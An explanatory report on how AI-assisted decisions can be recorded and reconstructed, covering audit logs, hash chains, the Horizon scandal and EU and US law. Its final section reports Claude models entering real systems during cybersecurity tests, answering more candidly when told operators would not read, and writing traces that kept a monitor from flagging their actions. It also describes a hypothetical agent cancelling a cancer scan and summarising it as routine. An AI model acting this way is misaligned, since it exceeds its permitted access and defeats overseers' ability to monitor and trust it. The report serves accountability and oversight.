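- a copy of any outside data as it was when the agent read it
- the model version and the details of the server
- the rule that turned the steps into a decision

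The record should also identify steps that must not be repeated, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. According to Mahale, making the randomness recoverable adds no overhead if designers plan for it, but they can't add this later. A hospital that rents its model generally has no access to the provider's random draws, so swapping the note many times would show only how the agent usually behaves.

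The investigator must also decide what "caused" means. In 60 runs of the example, Mahale compared this method with a rule that looks for the point at which the outcome became settled. The two identified different steps in 52 runs. The rule identified the recommendation, which settled the outcome, while Mahale's method identified the retrieval, which made the difference to the outcome. An expert who tells an inquiry that a step "caused" the harm should explain which of these two meanings they intend.

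### What a sufficient record contains

In the triage case, the hospital would need the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Patient and case | The patient's number, what the nurse searched for, and a case number that links all the entries |
| Input | Temperature 37.9, the other measurements, the nurse's notes and any documents the model retrieved |
| Versions and settings | Model version, system prompt, seed if there is one, and server hardware and software |
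| Model output | 0.62 |
| Rules applied | The boundary of 0.65 between amber and red, and the version of the rule |
| Screen as displayed | "Amber, review within four hours", with every other warning or number on the screen |
| Times | When the model produced the score, when the label appeared, and when the nurse opened and closed the record |
| Action | The nurse chose "send home" |
| Stated reason | "Looks well, will return if worse", typed before the patient left |

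The log should include a copy of the input the model received. If it only points to the patient's file and someone later corrects the temperature there to 39.7, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored a high fever. The log should also record who or what made each entry, because "Label changed to amber" means something different if a nurse made the change than if the software did.

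The stated reason establishes what the nurse was willing to write before knowing the outcome. It can't prove what the nurse was thinking, and busy staff may type the same phrase for every patient.

### Saving the screen or redrawing it

The hospital could save an image of the screen, or save the data and the version of the interface so that it can redraw the screen later. If the nurse's screen had failed to refresh, or had another patient's record open, an image taken on the nurse's computer would capture that. A reconstruction from the hospital's central data would show what the screen should have displayed, but the dispute could be about whether it did.

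But an image is hard to search, may contain other patients' details and omits anything the nurse would have had to scroll down to see. If a central server generates the image, it also has the same weakness as a redrawn screen.

Saved data takes up less space and allows more tests. An investigator could redraw the screen with the warning in larger type and see whether other nurses notice it. The hospital would have to keep the old interface working, with the same fonts and screen size, since a line visible on a desktop monitor might have been off the bottom of a tablet.

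Storage costs are not a good reason to avoid saving images. If an image takes 200 kilobytes and the hospital saves ten for each of 300 patients a day, that comes to about 220 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. As a sensible compromise, the nurse's computer could report the text it displayed every time, and also save an image when the nurse makes an important decision, such as sending a patient home.

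### Making later changes visible

A complete record isn't much use if the hospital could have rewritten it after the patient came to harm. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that software computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, nobody can in practice find other data with the same hash.

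In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry 2 to "red" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:04, model output 0.62 | a41f | a41f |
| 2. 14:05, screen shows "amber" | 7c02 | e95b |
| 3. 14:07, nurse sends patient home | 33d8 | 5b16 |

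Suppose a manager later changes "amber" to "red" in entry 2 to make it look as if the nurse ignored a warning. The entry no longer matches its hash, 7c02. The manager can replace that hash with the new one, e95b, but then entry 3 no longer matches its own hash, which the software computed using 7c02. If the manager recomputes entry 3's hash too, the log is consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone.

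The chain therefore needs an outside party that keeps the latest hash. If the hospital's software automatically sent 33d8 to a regulator or another independent body at 14:08, the altered log, which now ends in 5b16, won't match. Deleting an entry would also cause a mismatch. A mismatch proves that someone changed the log after 14:08, but not who did it or what the log originally contained. The software has to send hashes often, because the outside party can't detect changes made before it receives one.

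A hash chain cannot detect entries that were false when they were recorded. If the nurse typed 37.9 instead of 39.7, the chain preserves the wrong temperature. If the log records "amber" because the server sent that label, but the nurse's screen had frozen on an earlier one, every hash will still match. The chain also cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote. If the hospital had configured the log to leave out warnings, the chain would show no gap where the warning should be.

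Finding errors like these requires a second record that someone else created. The thermometer may have stored its own reading. If the provider billed the hospital for 412 requests that day and the log contains 411, the log is missing one.

### Privacy, staff and cost

A record this detailed creates another copy of sensitive information about every patient, very few of whom will ever be the subject of an inquiry. Storing only hashes is one way to reduce this risk. The hazard-analysis tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default for each prompt and response. An investigator can use the hashes to check whether a text produced later is the one the model received, but can't use them to recover a text that nobody kept. For an inquiry into one patient's care, the hospital would need the text itself.

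Hashes don't reliably hide short entries either. If the label can only be green, amber or red, anyone can compute the hash of each and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. The hospital can then delete a patient's details when it no longer needs them, and the chain of hashes will still show whether anyone has altered the remaining entries.

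The same log also shows how long a nurse spent on each patient and how often the nurse disagreed with the model, so a manager could use it to monitor staff or rank nurses by speed. Pilots have objected to cockpit cameras over similar concerns. The hospital could allow access to the log only to investigate specific incidents, record every time someone opens it, and give the nurse the same access as the managers. Without such rules, staff would have good reason to oppose the record, or to write only what protects them.

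Recording reasons takes time as well. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with an AI system's false alarms, which can slow them down and cause resentment. If a hospital requires a reason only when staff disagree with the model, agreeing becomes the quicker option. Requiring a brief reason for every patient sent home, whatever the model's label, would be fairer.

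Being able to replay a decision is likely to cost more than keeping a record of it. Batch-invariant software made one of Suzuki's tests take 18% longer. The hospital would also have to archive the model, its software and its drivers, and the right kind of chip might still be unavailable ten years later, which could leave only the saved outputs. A small hospital could reasonably keep the inputs, outputs and displayed text for every patient, and pay for exact replay only where a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

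Deciding how long to keep everything is harder. The legal minimum for logs can be as short as six months, and a family may learn only later that software played a part in the decision. The hospital could keep the short text record for as long as a patient can bring a claim, delete the screen images sooner, and stop all deletion for a case once anyone reports harm. Some harm will be discovered after the images are deleted, but keeping every patient's images for decades would expose far more people to a data breach.

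### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Even a detailed log can do great damage if the organisation that controls it is also the accuser. From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, a non-AI accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

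The Post Office was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also controlled access to the evidence. Fujitsu held the detailed logs and supplied them at the Post Office's request, while subpostmasters had only limited reports to work out why their accounts didn't balance. Many couldn't explain the shortfalls, and the Post Office treated that as a sign of guilt.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu employees could add or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the early version of Horizon, some of these transactions could look as if the subpostmaster had made them.

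The software could cause the same confusion by itself. In 2013, Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, examined a disputed transaction at a branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire. The logs appeared to show that the subpostmaster had cancelled it, but Horizon had cancelled it automatically after a connection failed. Rose warned that the logs the Post Office normally used did not make such automatic corrections clear.

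Tamper protection did not solve this problem. Fujitsu computed checksums, which work much like hashes, for its archived logs and checked them when it retrieved a file. A matching checksum was evidence that nobody had changed the file in the archive, but a file that recorded a false shortfall would also pass the check.

Evidence about Horizon's faults was also at risk. In 2013, the Post Office began holding regular meetings to collect reports of problems with the system. Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised it, wrote that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes. A hash chain on the transaction logs would not have revealed this.

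The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. The Post Office had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing, without the records they needed. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

A hospital that accuses its triage nurse of ignoring a red label would be in a similar position to the Post Office. Before answering the accusation, the nurse should be given the original log, access to an independent expert who can examine it, a list of the system's known faults, and the names of everyone who could have changed the log's entries.

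## What does the law require to be explained and recorded?

If the hospital in the invented triage case is in the European Union, the most detailed rules for its system are in the EU's AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including emergency patient triage, credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text.

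None of the Act's rules on logging, human oversight, incidents or explanations expressly requires anyone to save what appeared on the nurse's screen. Some could still lead to it being saved, depending on how courts and companies interpret them.

### Logging

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help identify when a system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor how it operates when deployers use it. These purposes do not include reconstructing a decision about an individual patient.

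The Act specifies the minimum that a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result, but it need not include what those people saw on the screen.

For a triage system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. It could log 0.62 and the time, leave out the label "amber", and argue that it had complied. The hospital could reply that it can't monitor how a system operates without knowing which labels its staff received. The hospital's reading of the third task is sensible, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

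Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the hospital each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An inquiry that starts three years after the patient's visit could therefore find that the model is still fully documented but the logs of the visit have been deleted.

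These duties also cover only logs that the AI system itself generates. If the hospital's patient-record software turns the score into a label and displays it, the duties may not cover that software's records. They are therefore least likely to cover the displayed output when the model's provider did not build the display.

### Human oversight and incidents

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to give these people the necessary training, authority and support.

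The nurse could use these articles to argue that the "amber" label made correct interpretation impossible because nothing showed that the score was close to the red boundary. To prove this, the nurse would need a record of what the screen displayed, which Article 14 doesn't require anyone to save.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. The provider must report one within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the model that an investigator would want to replay, but not the screen, the hospital's own software or the nurse's notes.

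If the triage system is also a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of incidents that breach fundamental rights, and a patient's death would fall under medical device law. In September 2025, the European Commission consulted on guidance about incident reports, but it had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the amended Act.

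The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance, which investigators would find very useful. But this power covers only systems that the Office supervises, mainly those where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, and those built into very large online platforms. A triage system from a small supplier would normally fall under a national authority.

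### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used an Annex III system in a decision about them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

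Article 86 gives the patient a right to an explanation of the decision, including what the nurse did, so a chart showing how much each input contributed to the 0.62 would not be enough. The hospital would have to explain that the nurse received an amber label, what else the nurse considered, and why the patient went home. It can hardly do this accurately without knowing what the nurse saw, so Article 86 indirectly covers the output shown to the nurse. But it gives the patient no right to a copy of the screen, and a hospital that has no copy could offer a plausible reconstruction that nobody can check.

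*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly. The wording of Article 86 supports this, because the "main elements" of a loan refusal could include the lender's cut-off and its reason for setting it there, and an explanation method can't find either in the model.

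The right to an explanation under Article 86 is enforced more weakly than the duty to keep logs. Deployers that breach Article 26, which includes the logging duty, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). The Act does not list Article 86 among the provisions that carry these fines, so penalties depend largely on national law. A patient can complain to the national authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had not yet appointed all of their authorities.

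### Has Article 86 applied since August 2026?

Mahale points to a 16-month period in which people would have a right to an explanation but no one would have to keep the records that could support one. On this reading, Article 86, which grants the right, has applied since 2 August 2026, while the EU postponed the logging duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

The wording of the Act strongly supports applying Article 86 from 2 August 2026. Article 113 applies the Act from that date with listed exceptions, and the relevant exception covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules on logging, oversight and deployers' duties, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise gives 2 August as the start date for everything not already in force or postponed by the amendment.

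*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the right has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The best support for this is that Article 86 covers only output from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III.

One argument for the August date is that the words "listed in Annex III" identify the systems well enough without Article 6. But Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and the EU postponed that exemption too. On that reading, the right would cover more systems now than after the high-risk rules start, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted.

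Article 111(2) creates a bigger problem for the August date. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a listed triage system is already high-risk, it is in use before December 2027, so the exemption seems to free the hospital from Article 86. If the system is not yet high-risk, Article 86 doesn't cover it at all. Either way, the patient can't enforce the right today.

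This argument also has a weakness, because reading Article 111(2) so literally would exempt a high-risk chatbot's operator from the transparency rules that began in August 2026, simply because the chatbot was high-risk. A court might avoid that result by limiting the exemption to the postponed duties, and the dispute would then depend on Article 6 again.

The December 2027 reading is better, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until then, a patient loses nothing by citing Article 86 in a request to the hospital, and the hospital would be unwise to ignore it. Many people won't know to ask, because the duty to tell them about a high-risk system's use is among those postponed.

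### Systems that may never have to keep a log

The exemption for existing systems will matter long after 2027. Its cut-off moved with the new deadlines, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, explains in a recital that the exemption applies to a type and model of system. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same.

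A private hospital could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 triage system in 2029 without any duty under the Act to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. For other systems, the duty to comply depends on whether an update counts as a "significant" change, which gives suppliers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

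Logging duties start on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, rather than because of their use. The EU's reasons for the delays, given in the recitals, include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

One of the late standards is prEN 18229-1, the European standards bodies' draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The "pr" marks a draft, which gives no such protection. For now, an inquiry has no agreed European list of events to check a triage system's log against.

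The final standard will matter more than the wording of Article 12. If it requires systems to log the label or text passed to the user, most new products will probably do so. If it requires them to log only the model output, a provider could comply fully and still leave an inquiry without a record of what the nurse was shown.

### The GDPR and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years lawyers disputed whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the clearest reference to such a right is in a non-binding recital. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted the right would be effective, because the rules on automated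 decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing.

The Court of Justice clarified the right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also reads the ruling as requiring some form of explanation.

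The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An organisation can establish this counterfactual by rerunning the preserved model on the changed data. An explanation drawn from a substitute model is harder to defend, because the court required organisations to explain the principles actually applied.

Companies can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The court held that they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

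The word "solely" is still an obstacle in the triage case, because a nurse made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The patient could argue that the nurse drew strongly on "amber". The hospital would answer that the nurse examined the patient. Evidence of how closely the nurses normally followed the labels would then matter.

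That argument doesn't affect a simpler part of Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, whether or not a machine made the decision. A stored label about a patient is personal data, so the patient could ask for it and normally receive it within a month, but only if the hospital saved it. For someone who wants to know what the nurse saw, this right may be more useful than the right to an explanation.

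The EU may change these rules. Proposed changes to the GDPR, from the same package as the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Withholding evidence in a product liability claim

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not careless, for defects that cause injury, property damage or loss of data. A patient injured because of a faulty triage model could claim under it, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan could not.

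The patient would have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Missing evidence now counts against the company in the patient's own case, which helps the patient in a way that a regulator's fine does not. However, a presumption of defect does not settle whether the defect caused the harm. If the nurse never saw the label, a defective model might have made no difference. The directive contains separate presumptions about causation, including one for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

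The disclosure rule covers only evidence the manufacturer has. A company that never logged anything can still face another presumption in the directive, which applies to products that break mandatory safety requirements. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as EU or national law requires.

But until an Annex III system has to comply with Article 12, the AI Act imposes no logging duty that could support this presumption, although other laws may. A triage system sold in January 2027 could be covered by the new liability rules but not by the AI Act's logging duty. Postponing the logging duties has therefore also weakened the patient's position in a claim for damages.

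The directive also mainly targets manufacturers, but the hospital usually holds the best evidence about the screen. The Commission had proposed a companion law on fault-based claims, under which a user of a high-risk system who withheld evidence could have been presumed at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a claim against the hospital depends largely on national law.

### Credit refusals in the United States

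US law has long given people a right to an explanation of credit decisions, but it gives them no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say how to get them.

Regulation B expressly rules out the explanation that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". If the loan officer's screen showed only "580, decline", repeating those words to the applicant would break the law. The lender has to identify the factors that actually lowered the score, even if the model is complicated.

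The official commentary permits different ways of choosing these factors. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different main reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 30 |
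| Use of existing credit | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 15 points short on credit history and 10 on use of credit. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 10 points short on credit history and 25 on use of credit, so use of credit becomes the main reason. The choice of baseline in SHAP poses the same problem. The law allows either comparison, so a lawful letter can put either reason first.

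Lenders must also generally keep a consumer credit application, and any recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This probably includes a recorded score that a loan officer relied on. A lender that decides mechanically is allowed to keep only the information it entered into the system, which is enough to check for typing errors but not to reproduce the decision.

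### Access to consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people access to some of the information used in a credit decision. If a lender refuses credit because of a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

The duty is stricter for employers, who must give a person a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it. This comes closer than any article of the AI Act to a right to see what the decision-maker saw. It also lets the person point out a mistake, such as confusion with someone of the same name, before losing the job.

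The Act applies only to reports from outside agencies that collect information about people, so it wouldn't cover an employer's own model scoring the answers on an application form.

### California's newer rules

Regulations under California's privacy law took effect in January 2026. They will let people ask a business about the logic of an automated tool it used for a significant decision about them, and about how it used the tool's output in that decision. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated tools for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the regulations.

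These rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if it involves a person who understands the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that relies on this exemption should be able to prove that its reviewer did more than click "accept", so it has a practical reason to keep records of the review.

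The second set of rules, in force since October 2025, concerns discrimination at work. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used in a system and data resulting from its use. The definition includes systems that only help a person decide. A candidate's score and ranking plainly result from using such a system, so employers must keep the model output and probably the label shown to the recruiter. It is less clear that they must preserve the layout, such as which page of results the candidate appeared on.

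California's employment rule is therefore better suited to reconstructing a decision than Article 12 of the AI Act, although its text is much shorter. It covers the data behind individual decisions, requires that data to be kept eight times as long as the EU minimum, and already applies.

### Machine evidence in court

To use a saved score or screen as evidence in a US federal court, a party must first show that it is what they say it is. They can do this for the output of a computer process with evidence that the process gives accurate results. A qualified person can also compare hashes and certify that a copy matches the original, which often removes the need to call a witness to authenticate it.

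Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence separately requires an expert who estimates a patient's risk to use sufficient data and reliable methods. A party might try to avoid this requirement by offering a model's output without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to such output, except when it comes from simple scientific instruments. Public comments closed in February 2026. Under the usual timetable, no resulting rule could take effect before December 2027.

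How much the court needs to know about the model depends on what the output is offered to prove. If the hospital offers the 0.62 to prove that the patient was at moderate risk, the court needs to know whether the model was reliable. If it offers the screen only to prove that the nurse saw "amber", the label's accuracy doesn't matter, and the court mainly needs to know whether the record is genuine. The proposed rule would probably make little difference to the second use, because a witness who says "the screen showed amber" is not giving an expert opinion.

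In 1999, Parliament repealed the requirement that prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record show that the computer had been working properly. Courts then presumed that it had been, unless there was evidence to the contrary. In the Horizon prosecutions, the subpostmasters needed evidence of faults to challenge that presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

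In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed that any change should not cover routine digital evidence, such as text messages and photographs. It would be hard to decide whether a triage log counts as routine, because a saved image of the screen resembles a photograph, but complex software produced the score it shows.

The Criminal Justice Act 2003 has a narrower rule that already helps with errors in the input. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, a criminal court can't accept it as evidence of the fact stated unless someone proves that the information was accurate. A prosecutor who wanted to use the 0.62 to prove the patient's risk would therefore have to prove that the information entered was accurate, including the mistyped temperature.

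### Who pays for a missing record

US federal courts can also penalise a party that loses electronic evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the party should have preserved the evidence for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace what it lost. The judge can order measures to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

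The laws differ in whether they require reasons, records or both, and in who suffers when a record is missing.

| Law | Reasons required | Records required | If records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | None | System events, for at least six months; from December 2027 for Annex III | A fine, which does not go to the injured person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements; start date disputed | None directly | Mostly national penalties |
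| GDPR, Article 15 | The logic actually applied, for automated decisions | A copy of personal data already held | Little help if nobody saved the data |
| Product Liability Directive | None | Relevant evidence the manufacturer has, if a court orders disclosure | A presumption that the product was defective |
| US credit law | Specific principal reasons | Information used in the evaluation, for 25 months | Possible damages or action by a regulator |
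| California employment rules | None | Data used in and produced by the system, for four years | Action by the state's civil rights agency |
| US Rule 37(e) | None | Evidence relevant to an expected lawsuit | Anything from extra evidence to losing the case |

Several of these penalties are for losing, deleting or withholding an existing record. A hospital that saves every screen and deletes one after a complaint could face serious penalties, while a hospital that never saved any may have broken no specific rule, even though its nurse and patient lack the same evidence. Lawmakers could remove this advantage of not keeping records by requiring high-risk systems to record the output they pass to a person. The unfinished European standard is an obvious place to add that requirement first.

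## What if no person saw the output?

A duty to record the output passed to a person doesn't help when the software passes its output straight to other software. Suppose the hospital removes the nurse from the triage case. A patient types their symptoms into a tablet, the model computes 0.62, and a printer prints a slip with instructions to go home and wait for a phone call the next day. No staff member sees the score or the label before the patient leaves.

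The argument about the nurse's screen depends on the nurse having acted on it, so it doesn't apply here. But someone had earlier chosen to send home everyone who scored below 0.65, and someone had approved the plan. An inquiry can ask what those people had in front of them when they decided, as it would with the nurse. If a director approved the plan after reading a two-page summary of the tests, that summary is the closest equivalent to the amber label. If it left out how often the model missed sepsis, the director could say it was misleading, although a director has weeks to ask for the figure, rather than the minutes a nurse has.

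### What an agent leaves behind

AI agents make this harder because they choose many of their own steps. In another invented case, a hospital uses an agent to shorten its waiting list for follow-up appointments, and the agent cancels a scan that would have shown that a patient's cancer had returned.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent cancelled 340 appointments between 02:10 and 02:26 | What happened, and whether anyone could have stepped in |
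| Instructions | "Cancel follow-ups that are no longer needed" | What the hospital asked for |
| Permissions | The agent could cancel appointments in every department | Who made the harm possible |
| Approved summary | "Cancel 340 routine follow-ups", approved by a manager at 17:40 the day before | What the manager knew |

The agent made one cancellation every three seconds, too fast for anyone to review as it happened. The manager's approval was the last human decision, and the manager saw only the summary. The argument about the nurse's screen therefore applies to the manager too, including the question of what else was one click away. The manager has a stronger defence if the agent wrote the summary and wrongly described the scan as routine. Whoever gave the agent access to cancer appointments is accountable for granting it, regardless of why the agent acted as it did.

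The inquiry should take the list of actions from the appointment system, because an agent's own report of its work may be wrong. The rest of the record has no settled standard. Mahale cites a survey that found no agreed definitions for measuring how well an agent's records trace its steps.

### The 2026 security-test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of data hidden on a practice system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The seven runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours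 of active work, and no person took part while they ran.

The main evidence was the stored transcripts, which record in order what a model read, wrote and did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of them. It missed a batch and found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator that had agreed to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them without finding another incident as serious. Although Anthropic had a complete archive, it had not known everything in it. Anthropic also used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, which is another good reason to want METR's separate investigation.

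The reasoning traces misled Anthropic at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have relied on the models' own words to make "such strong claims about what Claude believed."

Several tests on the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original trace, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of actions. Anthropic also reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of traces in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose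 from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to continue.

The model's later answers were no more dependable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note its operators would not read.

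The traces even made the harm harder to detect. An automated monitor that read them flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. With the traces removed, it flagged about half. But in another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have missed the problem if the model had not written about the harm it noticed. An organisation should therefore keep the traces, but also check the actions without them.

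Claude Opus 4.7's trace was more informative. The model wrote that it was dealing with a real company, whose name was nearly the same as the fictional one in the exercise, and assumed that the company was part of the test. In reruns, it took action against the real system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. None of the original instructions specified which systems the models could enter, so the people who wrote them bear some responsibility.

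The list of actions was enough to reveal another human failure. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped it from doing so. It tried seven more times.

### What Anthropic concluded, and how sure it was

Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let them continue, and their recklessness in pursuing a task. It considered the incidents serious but not a new kind of failure, and found no sign of coordination between models, concealment or goals beyond the assigned exercise.

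Anthropic was much less sure what had gone on inside Mythos 5. Measurements of the network's activity contained a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the trace described the environment as simulated. Anthropic says this is only weak evidence that the trace and the internal state differed, because the tool that translates the activity into words can produce claims that have no basis in the activity. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They also found no single cause in the training.

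Anthropic still trusts traces and follow-up answers most, since researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is debatable, because relying on the traces caused the mistake in July and the reruns did much to expose it. The reruns are weaker in one respect, because they start in the middle of a transcript that already contains bad behaviour. But they can show that the original run was unusual. The research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time.

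Much of the responsibility doesn't depend on what Mythos 5 "believed". Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It chose the version without them, largely because employees found it more usable, although its tests had shown a small decline in alignment. It is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. An inquiry could establish from ordinary company records who made that choice and what test results they had seen.

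A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came to light when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in this test, so an inquiry would have to ask whether that permission was reasonable and what limits came with it.

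### What regulators have asked for

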